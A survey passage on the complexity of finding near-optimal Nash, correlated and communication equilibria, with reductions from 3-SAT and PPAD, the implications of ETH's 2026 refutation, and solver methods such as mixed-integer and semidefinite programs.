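1. A theorem by Irit Dinur turns the original formula, with s variables and clauses in total, into a formula of size S that is larger only by a factor polynomial in log s. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one. If not, every assignment makes at least a fixed share of the new formula's clauses false.
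2. The reduction splits the new formula's variables into about √S groups and its clauses into about √S groups. Each group has at most 2√S members.
3. The referee picks a group of variables and a group of clauses at random. Player 1 gives truth values for the variables. Player 2 gives truth values for all variables that appear in the clauses.
4. The players win if Player 2's values make every clause in the group true and the players agree on every variable they share.

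With groups of this size, a typical pair of questions has a few variables in common. Researchers call this technique birthday repetition, after the birthday paradox, because a fairly small group of people often contains two with the same birthday for the same reason. The players can always win if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise they lose with probability at least some constant δ.

Grouping the variables also keeps the game much smaller than a list of all assignments. With 10,000 variables in 100 groups of 100, Player 1 has 100 questions with about 10³⁰ answers each, whereas the formula has about 10³⁰¹⁰ assignments.

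Deligkas and colleagues turn the free game into a bimatrix game. Each player chooses a question and an answer, and both get 1 if these choices would win the free game. To make the players choose their questions evenly, each can also bet on half of the other's questions. A successful bet takes slightly less than 4 from the opponent, and a failed one takes nothing.

Against an opponent who chooses all questions equally often, a bet pays slightly less than 2 on average. Someone who always wins the free game gets 1, so switching to a bet would gain slightly less than 1. The reduction sets the allowed gain just high enough to permit this. If the opponent favoured some questions, betting on them would gain more than is allowed. Bets only move payoffs from one player to the other, so players who reach a high total must nearly always be answering questions.

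If the formula is satisfiable, some approximate equilibrium therefore has a total of 2. Otherwise, every approximate equilibrium has a total lower by at least some constant. Payoffs range from about −4 to 4, so rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 divides the allowed gain by 8, which gives the limit of 1/8. The equilibrium with a total of 2 is only approximate, since a player could still gain by betting, so this result is about coming close to the best ε-equilibrium.

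Let M be the number of strategies per player in this game. There is one strategy for each pair of a question and an answer and one for each bet, so M is about 2^√s, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Sampling takes roughly M^(log M) steps, which is about 2^s, or about as long as trying all assignments. Under ETH, no algorithm could be much faster, so finding a near-best ε-equilibrium would take at least M^(log M/(log log M)^a) steps for some constant a.

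Deligkas and colleagues derive similar bounds for other questions about ε-equilibria, such as whether there is one that gives both players at least a given payoff, or one that uses only certain strategies.

### After the refutation of ETH

OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, though OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the full 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof of the refutation in November.

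The algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's version tries all assignments unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general design can beat older methods on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

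The refutation removes the assumption behind a lower bound for approximate equilibria but doesn't provide a faster algorithm for finding them. As Fortnow notes on the Computational Complexity blog, the consequences of ETH may still be true. The size of the games in the reduction indicates how much of the evidence remains.

A polynomial-time algorithm for finding near-best ε-equilibria would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(c√s) steps for some constant c, since M is about 2^√s. The new algorithm is much slower. If s is one million, √s is 1,000, while the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is about 970,000, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors in the reduction. A polynomial-time algorithm for near-best ε-equilibria would therefore be a much bigger breakthrough for 3-SAT than the refutation of ETH was.

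Nearly the same lower bound holds under assumptions slightly weaker than ETH. The next table lists the assumptions from strongest to weakest.

| If 3-SAT takes at least ... | then near-best ε-equilibria take at least ... | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(cs) steps for some c > 0 (ETH) | M^(log M/(log log M)^a) steps for some a | false |
| 2^(s/(log s)^b) steps for some b | M^(log M/(log log M)^a) steps, with a larger a | false for b < 1/2, open for b ≥ 1/2 |
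| 2^(s^(1−δ)) steps for every δ > 0 | M^((log M)^(1−δ)) steps for every δ > 0 | open |
| 2^(√s · (log s)^b) steps for every b | more than any polynomial in M | open |

The calculation is the same in each row. For example, suppose an algorithm takes M^((log M)^(1−δ)) = 2^((log M)^(2−δ)) steps. Since log M is about √s, this is about 2^(s^(1−δ/2)) steps, which the third assumption rules out.

Under the assumption in the second row, the bound of Deligkas and colleagues can keep its original form. The reduction already loses logarithmic factors, and the new 3-SAT algorithm saves less than one such factor, so a larger constant a makes up for the difference. Brunner and colleagues attribute a family of assumptions like this one to Li.

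The third row assumes the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that this hypothesis is the same whether one measures a formula by its length or by its number of variables. They also prove a general theorem for reductions like this one, where the logarithm of the output's size is about √s. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's original bound already had the weaker form in this row, because their proof started from a version of the PCP theorem that makes formulas somewhat longer than Dinur's version does.

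### Finding any approximate equilibrium

The lower bounds above are for finding near-best equilibria. The evidence that it is hard to find any ε-equilibrium at all rests on a separate assumption, ETH for PPAD. Under this assumption, the End-of-the-Line problem takes at least 2^(n/(log n)^b) steps for some b, where n is the total length of the descriptions of its two circuits.

Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, under this assumption, there is a small constant ε for which finding any ε-equilibrium of a bimatrix game takes quasi-polynomial time. With N strategies per player, no algorithm can always finish within N^((log N)^(1−δ)) steps, for any fixed δ > 0. The sampling algorithm is therefore close to optimal. Near-best equilibria are no easier to find for that ε, since each is itself an ε-equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues note that Rubinstein's ε is orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.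 For larger values of ε, only the results about near-best equilibria apply.

The 3-SAT algorithm speeds up End-of-the-Line a little. A formula with about one variable per gate can describe both circuits and be satisfiable exactly when a new endpoint exists, so the algorithm can find one in 2^o(n) steps. But ETH for PPAD allows logarithmic savings in the exponent, so the refutations of ETH don't directly contradict it, as Deng and colleagues point out. The same translation to 3-SAT shows that ETH for PPAD is a stronger assumption than the Satisfiability Hypothesis. If 3-SAT took only 2^(n^0.9) steps, End-of-the-Line would take about as long, and both assumptions would be false.

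Before Rubinstein's proof, *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) derived a similar bound from two conjectures, ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD. Dinur's theorem, a version of the PCP theorem for NP, turns an unsatisfiable formula into one that is far from satisfiable. This has no direct counterpart in PPAD because every PPAD problem has a solution. The PCP for PPAD conjecture instead concerns games with many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. It states that it is PPAD-hard to find strategies where all but a small fixed share of players can gain at most a small fixed amount by changing their own strategy.

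OpenAI proved this conjecture in 2026 with a quasilinear reduction, which turns a PPAD problem of size n into a game with about n players, up to logarithmic factors. The number of players matters because birthday repetition turns an m-player game into a bimatrix game with about 2^√m strategies per player. If m is about n, a lower bound of 2^n becomes about 2^m, which is quasi-polynomial in the number of strategies. If m were n², the bound would be only 2^√m, which is polynomial and so wouldn't rule out a fast algorithm.

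For a fixed ε in bimatrix games, the theorem gives another proof of Rubinstein's result. It adds more when ε shrinks as the game grows. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, shows that sampling is still almost optimal in that case. The exponent must be at least (log N/ε²)^(1−δ) for every fixed δ > 0, so halving ε makes it almost four times as large. Golowich obtained this result with GPT-5.6, assuming both PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD. With the theorem, the result needs only ETH for PPAD.

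Ordinary birthday repetition gives only log N/ε in the exponent, because two small groups of variables rarely overlap. Golowich gives one player large groups and the other small ones, so that every pair has some overlap. The player with the large groups can choose only from a small set of answers, which keeps the number of strategies low. Mixtures of these answers can still represent all the values the proof needs. Golowich also proves a matching bound for free games under ETH. The proof uses ETH only to rule out running times of the form 2^(m^(1−η)), so the Satisfiability Hypothesis should be enough.

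The PCP for PPAD conjecture also implies that some problems are PPAD-hard, without any assumption about running times. For example, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses it to extend a hardness result from very small errors to a constant error. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the conjecture is equivalent to a statement about circuits in which a small share of the gates may give wrong results. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that such circuits become easy to solve once each gate may be off by 1/6 or more.

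For a fixed ε, a sampling-based algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium of a bimatrix game in quasi-polynomial time. If this problem were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would therefore have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. PPAD-completeness is known only when ε shrinks with the size of the game, for example as 1/n.

Even crude approximations become hard with more players. For k players, a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds a (1 − 1/k)-equilibrium. Better algorithms exist, but their guarantees also approach 1 as k grows. Deng and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable. If ETH for PPAD holds, then for every fixed ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, even if every payoff is 0 or 1.

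## Letting a mediator coordinate the players

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. Robert Aumann dropped this requirement in 1974 when he introduced correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately recommends to each player their part of it. No player gains by ignoring the advice if the others follow it. In matrix games, the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find. In game trees, the difficulty depends on when the mediator gives the advice and what the mediator remembers.

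### A linear program for matrix games

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the mediator draws row i and column j. The best correlated equilibrium of a bimatrix game is the solution of this linear program:

maximise the sum of pᵢⱼ(aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ) over all cells, subject to

- Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(aᵢⱼ − aₖⱼ) ≥ 0 for every row i and every other row k;
- Σᵢ pᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − bᵢₗ) ≥ 0 for every column j and every other column l;
- all pᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1.

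The first condition means that Player 1, on hearing "row i", can't gain by playing row k instead. The second is the same condition for Player 2. With m rows and n columns, there are mn variables and m(m − 1) + n(n − 1) such conditions, so the program can be solved in polynomial time.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare or yield:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
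|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Player 1 yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, and their payoffs total 9. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, for a total of about 9.33. If both drivers yielded, the total would be 12, but each would then prefer to dare.

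Let c be the probability that the mediator tells both players to yield, d₁ the probability that it tells only Player 1 to dare, d₂ the probability that it tells only Player 2 to dare, and b the probability that it tells both to dare. The program maximises the total expected payoff, 12c + 9d₁ + 9d₂. If Player 1 hears "yield", obeying is worth 6c + 2d₂ and daring is worth 7c, each divided by the probability of hearing "yield", so c can be at most 2d₂. The same comparison for Player 2 shows that c can be at most 2d₁. Player 1 obeys "dare" if 2b ≤ d₁, and Player 2 obeys it if 2b ≤ d₂.

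The first two conditions imply that c ≤ d₁ + d₂, so c is at most 1/2. The total, 9(c + d₁ + d₂) + 3c, is therefore at most 10.5. The mediator achieves this maximum with c = 1/2, d₁ = d₂ = 1/4 and b = 0. A driver who hears "yield" then knows that the other will yield with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 from either action.

### Why the problem becomes easy

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium that also satisfies pᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ, because the players randomise independently. In chicken, this condition is cb = d₁d₂. The mediator's best distribution violates it, since cb is 0 and d₁d₂ is 1/16.

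The product condition also makes the set of Nash equilibria non-convex. Tossing a coin to decide which driver dares gives an average of two Nash equilibria, but no pair of independent strategies produces that average. Without the product condition, all the constraints are linear, so any average of two correlated equilibria is another correlated equilibrium. The linear program also works for matrix games with more players, with one variable per cell.

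A mediator can remove the difficulty in Conitzer and Sandholm's satisfiability game, where a Nash equilibrium with a total payoff of 2n − 2 exists only if the formula is satisfiable. The mediator draws a random truth value for each of the n variables, then recommends a random true literal to each player, choosing the two literals independently. The recommended literals never contradict each other, so each player gets n − 1.

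If every clause contains at least three different variables, neither player gains by deviating. Playing a variable gives 0 with probability 1/n and n otherwise, which averages n − 1. The best clause to deviate to is one that contains the negation of the literal the player has heard. It has at least two other variables, and each adds at least 1/(2n) to the probability that the opponent's literal is in the clause. That probability is therefore at least 1/n, so the clause also gives at most n − 1 on average. The best correlated equilibrium thus has a total payoff of 2n − 2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The mediator doesn't need to find a satisfying assignment, because the assignment can change with every draw.

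### When the advice arrives

A mediator for a game tree could draw a complete plan for each player and give it to them before play. An equilibrium of this kind is called a normal-form correlated equilibrium, which is the same as a correlated equilibrium of the tree's matrix. The linear program still applies, but it needs a variable for each combination of complete plans, and there can be exponentially many combinations.

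*Computationally efficient coordination in game trees* (Forges and von Stengel, 2002) introduced the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which players receive each piece of advice only when they reach the decision it concerns. The timing matters in a job application example that Cheval and colleagues take from later work by Forges and von Stengel. An applicant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant sends an eager or a generic letter, and the company sees only the letter before accepting or rejecting the applicant.

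| | Applicant's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Company accepts a strong applicant | 4 | 10 |
| Company accepts a weak applicant | 6 | 0 |
| Company rejects the applicant | 0 | 6 |

When the mediator can give advice at each decision, it can toss a coin to choose one of the letters as a password for acceptance. It tells a strong applicant the password and suggests a random letter to a weak one, so a weak applicant is given the password half the time. When the company receives the password, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, so accepting pays 20/3 on average, more than the 6 from rejecting. The company rejects the other letter because only a weak applicant would send it. A weak applicant expects 3 from either letter and so has no reason to disobey. The expected total is 10, with 3.5 for the applicant and 6.5 for the company.

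This scheme fails if the applicant receives all the advice at the start. The applicant would hear "if strong, send the eager letter; if weak, send the generic one" before learning their type, and a weak applicant could then use the advice meant for a strong one. So in equilibrium both types must have the same chance α of acceptance. The company gets 5α from the applicants it accepts but could get 6α by rejecting them, so α must be 0. Cheval and colleagues report that the company always rejects in every normal-form correlated equilibrium, which gives a total of only 6.

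There are also coarse versions, in which players must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. They decide once, before play begins, in the normal-form coarse version, and again at each information set in the extensive-form coarse version. Suppose two players simultaneously choose "stop", "high" or "low". If either stops, both get 2. If one chooses high and the other low, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both choose high or both choose low, they get 0. A mediator who tosses a coin to decide who gets the 5 offers each player 3 on average. A player who refuses the advice in advance gets at most 2.5 on average, so both commit to following it. Without a commitment, the player who hears "low" would stop and get 2 instead of 1. The highest total payoff is 6 in the coarse version and 4 in the ordinary one.

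The fewer opportunities players have to deviate, the more equilibria there are. Every Nash equilibrium is a normal-form correlated equilibrium, and every normal-form correlated equilibrium is an extensive-form one. Every extensive-form correlated equilibrium also meets the definitions of both coarse versions. The linear-deviation correlated equilibria of Farina and Pipis lie between the normal-form and extensive-form versions, and players can approach them by repeatedly adjusting their strategies with an efficient learning algorithm. The best total never falls as the set of equilibria grows, but finding it doesn't necessarily become easier.

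### How hard the best correlated equilibrium of a tree is to find

The following table summarises how Cheval and colleagues classify the complexity of the threshold problem for trees with perfect recall. "Many players" means that the number of players is part of the input.

| Equilibrium | Two players, no chance | Two players, chance | Many players, no chance | Many players, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
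| Nash | NP-complete | NP-complete | ∃R-complete | ∃R-complete |
| Normal-form correlated | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Extensive-form correlated, and both coarse versions above | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Agent-form correlated, ordinary or coarse | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

With chance nodes, NP-hardness already follows from the satisfiability tree with common payoffs. A mediator can't raise the common payoff above that of the best pair of plans, because the expected payoff under any correlated distribution is a weighted average of the payoffs from individual pairs.

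Cheval and colleagues show that the problems in the last two rows are in NP by proving that the mediator needs only a short list of combinations of plans. The payoffs and the conditions for obedience depend on d probabilities, where d is polynomial in the size of the tree. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point in d dimensions that is a weighted average of other points is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them, so d + 1 combinations of plans can reproduce these probabilities. Those combinations are a short proof, and a linear program finds how often to use each.

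In the agent-form version, a player can deviate at only one information set and must follow the mediator's advice afterwards. This restriction makes the problem hard even for two players without chance. In Cheval and colleagues' proof, a spoiler can end the game with payoffs (−1, 2) or choose a clause of a formula and then one of its literals. The other player sees only the literal's variable and sets it to true or false. The payoffs are (−1, 2) if this makes the literal true and (0, 0) otherwise. A spoiler who chooses a clause against the mediator's advice must still pick the literal that the mediator recommends. A total payoff of 1 is therefore possible if and only if some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. If the spoiler could deviate freely, they could try to choose a false literal instead, and a satisfying assignment would no longer be enough.

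Finding an equilibrium, not necessarily the best one, takes polynomial time for all the correlated versions in the table except the normal-form one. Cheval and colleagues describe that case as a major open question.

### The complexity reversal

In matrix games, the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium, unless P = NP. Cheval and colleagues show that the reverse holds in trees with chance nodes and many players if the mediator gives all advice at the start. Finding the best equilibrium of this kind, called a normal-form correlated equilibrium, is PSPACE-hard, while finding the best Nash equilibrium is only ∃R-complete.

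They begin with a formula that consists of alternatives, such as "x₁ and x₂" or "not x₂ and not x₃", and ask whether it is true under every assignment. An assignment player receives a truth value for each variable from the mediator. A chance node then selects one of three kinds of test:

- **Compatibility.** The assignment player gives the value of one variable. A formula player, who doesn't know which variable it is, names one of the alternatives. The players pass if the value doesn't contradict that alternative.
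- **Knowledge.** Each variable has its own player, who must be able to name the values of all earlier variables.
- **Doubt.** The player for a variable can decline to bet, which passes the test, or bet on the variable's value and win or lose 1.

An extra player who never moves receives a payoff that makes the total 1 when the players pass and 0 otherwise. The total averages 1 only if the players pass every test. The compatibility tests therefore guarantee that every assignment the mediator uses satisfies the formula. Because of the knowledge tests, the player for x₃ knows x₁ and x₂ when deciding whether to bet on x₃. That player declines only if x₃ is equally likely to be true or false given those values. The mediator must therefore use all assignments equally often, so the formula must be true under all of them.

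With 100 variables, the mediator needs more than 10³⁰ assignments, so the list of plans is far too long to be a short proof. The construction depends on early advice because, if the mediator gave advice only at each decision, a player in the doubt test wouldn't have heard the values of the earlier variables. Removing the doubt tests for some variables lets the game also represent statements of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that ...", and deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete.

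The reversal holds unless ∃R = PSPACE, which became less plausible in 2026 with the proofs that ∃R lies in the counting hierarchy. It has been proved only for trees with chance nodes. An earlier version of Cheval and colleagues' paper claimed PSPACE-hardness for trees without them, using a generalisation of a construction by von Stengel and Forges. The researchers withdrew the claim after finding that the generalisation didn't support it. It remains open whether the problem is PSPACE-hard without chance nodes or with a fixed number of players. The best known algorithm builds the tree's matrix and takes exponential time, so the problem could also be harder than PSPACE.

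### When polynomial time is enough

von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, showed that a linear program of polynomial size describes all extensive-form correlated equilibria of two-player trees without chance nodes. Two information sets are connected if some path from the root passes through both. For each pair of moves at connected information sets, the program has a variable for the probability that the mediator's plans contain both moves and the players' own earlier moves that lead to them. These probabilities must satisfy linear equations like those of the sequence form.

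With chance nodes, these probabilities may fit together in pairs but not as a whole. In the job application, suppose that each piece of advice goes either way half the time, and that:

- a strong applicant should send the eager letter exactly when the company would accept an eager letter;
- a strong applicant should send the eager letter exactly when the company would accept a generic letter;
- a weak applicant should send the eager letter exactly when the company would accept an eager letter;
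- a weak applicant should send the eager letter exactly when the company would reject a generic letter.

Each rule can hold by itself, and the program checks only one pair of decisions at a time. But the first three together imply that a weak applicant should send the eager letter exactly when the company would accept a generic one, which contradicts the fourth. The program therefore allows probabilities that no mediator can produce.

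In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2020) identify a large class of trees, called triangle-free, where this can't happen. The definition involves two information sets of Player 1 that follow the same sequence of Player 1's moves, and two of Player 2's that follow the same sequence of Player 2's moves. There are four possible connections between the two pairs, and a tree is triangle-free if at most two of them exist for every such choice of pairs. The job application isn't triangle-free, because all four connections exist when either type can send either letter.

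If both players see the outcome of every chance move, the tree is always triangle-free. In the job application, the company would then also see the applicant's type, so it would have separate information sets for strong and weak applicants, and decisions about one type would have no connection to decisions about the other. Some trees with private chance moves are also triangle-free, such as one where Player 1 sees a coin toss and moves, and Player 2 then moves once without seeing the toss or Player 1's move.

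Farina and Sandholm prove that, for triangle-free trees, every corner of the region defined by the program's constraints has only zeros and ones as coordinates. Each corner is therefore a pair of complete plans, and every solution is a lottery over such pairs. As a result, the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, and so can the best equilibrium of either coarse version.

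Polynomial time can still be slow. Farina and Sandholm ran tests on the card game Goofspiel, in which players bid for prize cards drawn publicly from a shuffled deck. With five ranks of cards, the program has about 36 million variables for pairs of sequences. A commercial solver needed about 200 GB of memory, 90 minutes of preparation and more than 20 minutes for each iteration. A learning algorithm for finding a correlated equilibrium took about 6 seconds per iteration and reduced the constraint violation to 0.001 in 12 minutes.

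### Algorithms for the hard trees

*Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods that also work when a tree isn't triangle-free. The first is fast if the players have little private information. It divides the tree into public states, which are groups of nodes where all players know whether play has reached the group. Private information is measured by k, the largest number of private situations in any public state, totalled over all players. In two-player Kuhn poker, each player can hold one of three cards, so k is 6. With 52 different cards, it would be 104.

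The method combines the mediator's decisions into a directed network and solves a linear program on it. If each decision has at most b options and the tree has depth d, the size of the network is polynomial in the size of the tree, multiplied by one of these factors:

| Equilibrium | Factor |
|---|---|
| Normal-form coarse | (b + 1)ᵏ |
| Extensive-form coarse | (b + d)ᵏ |
| Extensive-form correlated | (bd)ᵏ |

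When all moves are public, as in poker, the first factor falls to 3ᵏ, which is 729 for Kuhn poker but about 4 × 10⁴⁹ with 52 cards. The depth appears in the other two factors because a player can deviate at many points. Zhang and colleagues prove that, unless FPT = W[1], no method for these two versions can optimise over all the mediator's possible distributions with a factor that depends only on k. Their proof doesn't rule out a method that finds the best equilibrium without being able to optimise over all distributions, but they know of none.

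The second method, two-sided column generation, is for two players and starts with a short list of the mediator's options. In each option, one player follows a fixed plan and the other randomises. A linear program finds the best equilibrium that the list allows, and an integer program then searches for the option that would improve it most. The algorithm adds this option and repeats until no option would improve the equilibrium. An older, one-sided version treats each option as fixed, while the two-sided version lets either player's strategy within an option change, so each option covers more possibilities.

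The next table shows how long each method took to find the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium, with a limit of 6 hours and 64 GB of memory. The polynomial-size program comes from von Stengel and Forges, and it isn't valid for the ride-sharing game because that game isn't triangle-free.

| Game | Leaves | k | Polynomial-size program | One-sided columns | Two-sided columns | Network method |
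|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, small | 1,072 | 8 | 0.28 s | 37 min | 2 min | 0.17 s |
| Battleship, large | 969,516 | 12 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | 57 min |
| Sheriff of Nottingham | 5,632 | 12 | 6.5 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 2.5 s |
| Ride sharing, small | 484 | 15 | not valid | 0.56 s | 0.41 s | 0.16 s |
| Ride sharing, larger | 4,096 | 44 | not valid | over 6 h | 6.6 min | out of memory |

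The number of leaves is a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. The network method solved a Battleship game with almost a million leaves but ran out of memory on a ride-sharing game with about 4,000, because k was much larger there.

### Mediators who listen and remember

The mediators described so far only give advice. In a communication equilibrium, players also report what they know, truthfully or not, and the mediator can use one player's report when advising another. In a certification equilibrium, players can prove some of their reports. A full-certification equilibrium is the case where players can withhold information but never lie.

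Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, prove that finding the best communication equilibrium takes polynomial time, even with many players and private chance moves. The same is true of the best certification equilibrium if any player who can pretend to have certain information can also send every message available to a player who really has it.

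The algorithm adds the mediator to the tree as an extra player. It need only consider mediators with whom the other players do best by being honest and obedient, so those players' equilibrium strategies are known in advance. Only one player at a time can deviate from these strategies, which keeps the enlarged tree polynomial in size. The mediator remembers all reports and so has perfect recall, which lets linear equations describe its strategy in sequence form. A linear program then maximises the players' total payoff, subject to the condition that no player gains by lying or disobeying. The enlarged tree's size is roughly quadratic in the original's for communication equilibria and almost linear for full certification.

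An extensive-form correlated equilibrium fits the same framework, but its mediator remembers only the exchange with the player who is about to move. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that the correlated versions they consider are hard to optimise because of this imperfect recall. Their framework doesn't cover the normal-form correlated equilibrium, where players receive their entire plans at once.

Remembering more doesn't always lead to a better outcome, because players can lie to a mediator who relies on their reports. In the job application, a weak applicant can claim to be strong and then follow the advice for strong applicants. Both types again have the same chance of acceptance, so the company always rejects and the total is 6. If strong applicants can prove that they are strong, the mediator can tell the company to accept those who do and reject the rest, and the total is 10.

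The experiments show the same trade-off. In a Sheriff game with 2,376 leaves, the best total is 10 for both extensive-form correlated and full-certification equilibria, but only 0.82 for communication equilibria. In the larger ride-sharing game from the table, passing information between drivers raises the best total from 10.79 with ordinary correlation to 11.46 with communication and 11.49 with full certification. The full-certification equilibrium took 0.19 seconds to compute, while the communication equilibrium took almost 8 minutes. Communication equilibria were often the slowest to compute, even though finding an optimal one is in P and finding an optimal correlated equilibrium is NP-hard.

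Zhang and Sandholm argue that many applications of correlated equilibria should use communication or certification equilibria instead, because a rational mediator would remember what the players report. The argument is convincing for a ride-sharing company, which receives its drivers' locations and can check them. It doesn't apply to a traffic light, which gives the same signals regardless of what the drivers know.

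## Which games and instances can be solved anyway

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual games can still be solved. General solvers handle matrix games of moderate size, and the best equilibrium is easy to find in some special classes of games.

### A mixed-integer program for matrix games

If an algorithm guesses which rows and columns the players use, a linear program finds the best equilibrium for that guess. In 2005, Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer made the guess part of the program. Each row i has a variable bᵢ, which is 0 if the row must be a best reply and 1 if Player 1 must not use it. The variables cⱼ do the same for Player 2's columns. Let U₁ and U₂ be the differences between each player's highest and lowest payoffs. The program is:

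maximise v₁ + v₂, subject to

- 0 ≤ v₁ − (Ay)ᵢ ≤ U₁bᵢ and xᵢ ≤ 1 − bᵢ for every row i;
- 0 ≤ v₂ − (Bᵀx)ⱼ ≤ U₂cⱼ and yⱼ ≤ 1 − cⱼ for every column j;
- the entries of x and of y are non-negative and add up to 1;
- every bᵢ and cⱼ is 0 or 1.

If bᵢ is 0, the payoff of row i must equal v₁. If bᵢ is 1, the payoff may be lower, but the row's probability must be zero. Other objectives need only small changes. For example, maximising the sum of all bᵢ and cⱼ gives an equilibrium in which the players use as few strategies as possible.

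A commercial solver handles such programs by branch and bound. It first lets every bᵢ and cⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The optimum of this program is an upper bound on the best total. The solver then picks one of these variables, sets it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and computes a new bound for each branch. It drops a branch when the bound is no higher than the total of an equilibrium it has already found.

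Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.9, mutual defection gives each 0.1, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The solver's first upper bound on the total payoff is 1.91, which is useless because no cell has a total above 1.8. The solver then branches on Player 1's variable for cooperating. This variable can't be 0, because that would require cooperating to be a best reply, and it never is. Setting it to 1 lowers the bound to 1.055. Doing the same for Player 2 lowers the bound to 0.2, the total in the only equilibrium. This game took two rounds of branching, but in the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

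Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer first tested how quickly their program finds any equilibrium. On games from GAMUT, a widely used library of game generators, it was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than an algorithm by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham that tries small sets of strategies first. On games whose equilibria all use a medium number of strategies, it was far faster than Porter, Nudelman and Shoham's algorithm but slower than Lemke–Howson. For finding the best equilibrium, it was orders of magnitude faster than extended versions of both older methods.

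*Identifying Socially Optimal Equilibria Using Combinatorial Properties of Nash Equilibria* (Dehghanian, Xie and Serban, 2024) tightens the bounds by adding inequalities that every equilibrium satisfies but many of the solver's fractional solutions violate. It also splits the program into smaller parts. The method outperformed a commercial solver working on the original program and found provably optimal equilibria for many of the test games.

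The same approach works for two-player trees with perfect recall. The sequence form describes an equilibrium with linear conditions and a list of the moves each player uses. A 0-or-1 variable for each sequence can replace the list.

### Listing all extreme equilibria

Another approach is to list equilibria and pick the best. A game can have infinitely many equilibria, but they form finitely many convex pieces, and listing the corners of these pieces, called extreme equilibria, is enough. Within a piece, v₁ depends linearly on Player 2's probabilities and v₂ on Player 1's, so the total v₁ + v₂ is highest at a corner.

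An algorithm can find a game's equilibria using the labels from the Lemke–Howson algorithm. It lists all corners of the two players' regions and keeps each pair of corners, one from each region, that together have every label. In the drivers' game, each region has four corners, so there are 16 pairs. The four pairs with every label are the three equilibria and the artificial starting point.

In 2001, Charles Audet, Pierre Hansen, Brigitte Jaumard and Gilles Savard listed all extreme equilibria of random games with up to 29 strategies per player. When one player had only five strategies, the other could have up to 700. Similar methods work for two-player game trees in sequence form.

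Listing every equilibrium is wasteful when a game has many. Suppose two players each choose one of n actions, and both get 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to mix evenly over the same non-empty set of actions, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, more than a billion for n = 30. A branch-and-bound solver can stop as soon as it finds an equilibrium with a total payoff of 2, because no outcome has a higher total.

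### Upper bounds from semidefinite programming

An upper bound can prove that an equilibrium is optimal even without a complete search. This happens when a quick method finds an equilibrium whose total payoff equals the bound. Ahmadi and Zhang (2017), in *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, compute such bounds in polynomial time.

Optimising over equilibria is hard because it involves products of unknown probabilities. Ahmadi and Zhang replace every product of two probabilities with a new variable and arrange these variables in a matrix. If the variables are products, the matrix has rank 1, but requiring rank 1 would make the problem hard again. They instead require the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries must also be non-negative and have the right row sums, and the entries that stand for xᵢyⱼ must form a correlated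 equilibrium. Maximising the total payoff under these conditions gives an upper bound on the total payoff of any Nash equilibrium. If the solution has rank 1, it also gives the best equilibrium.

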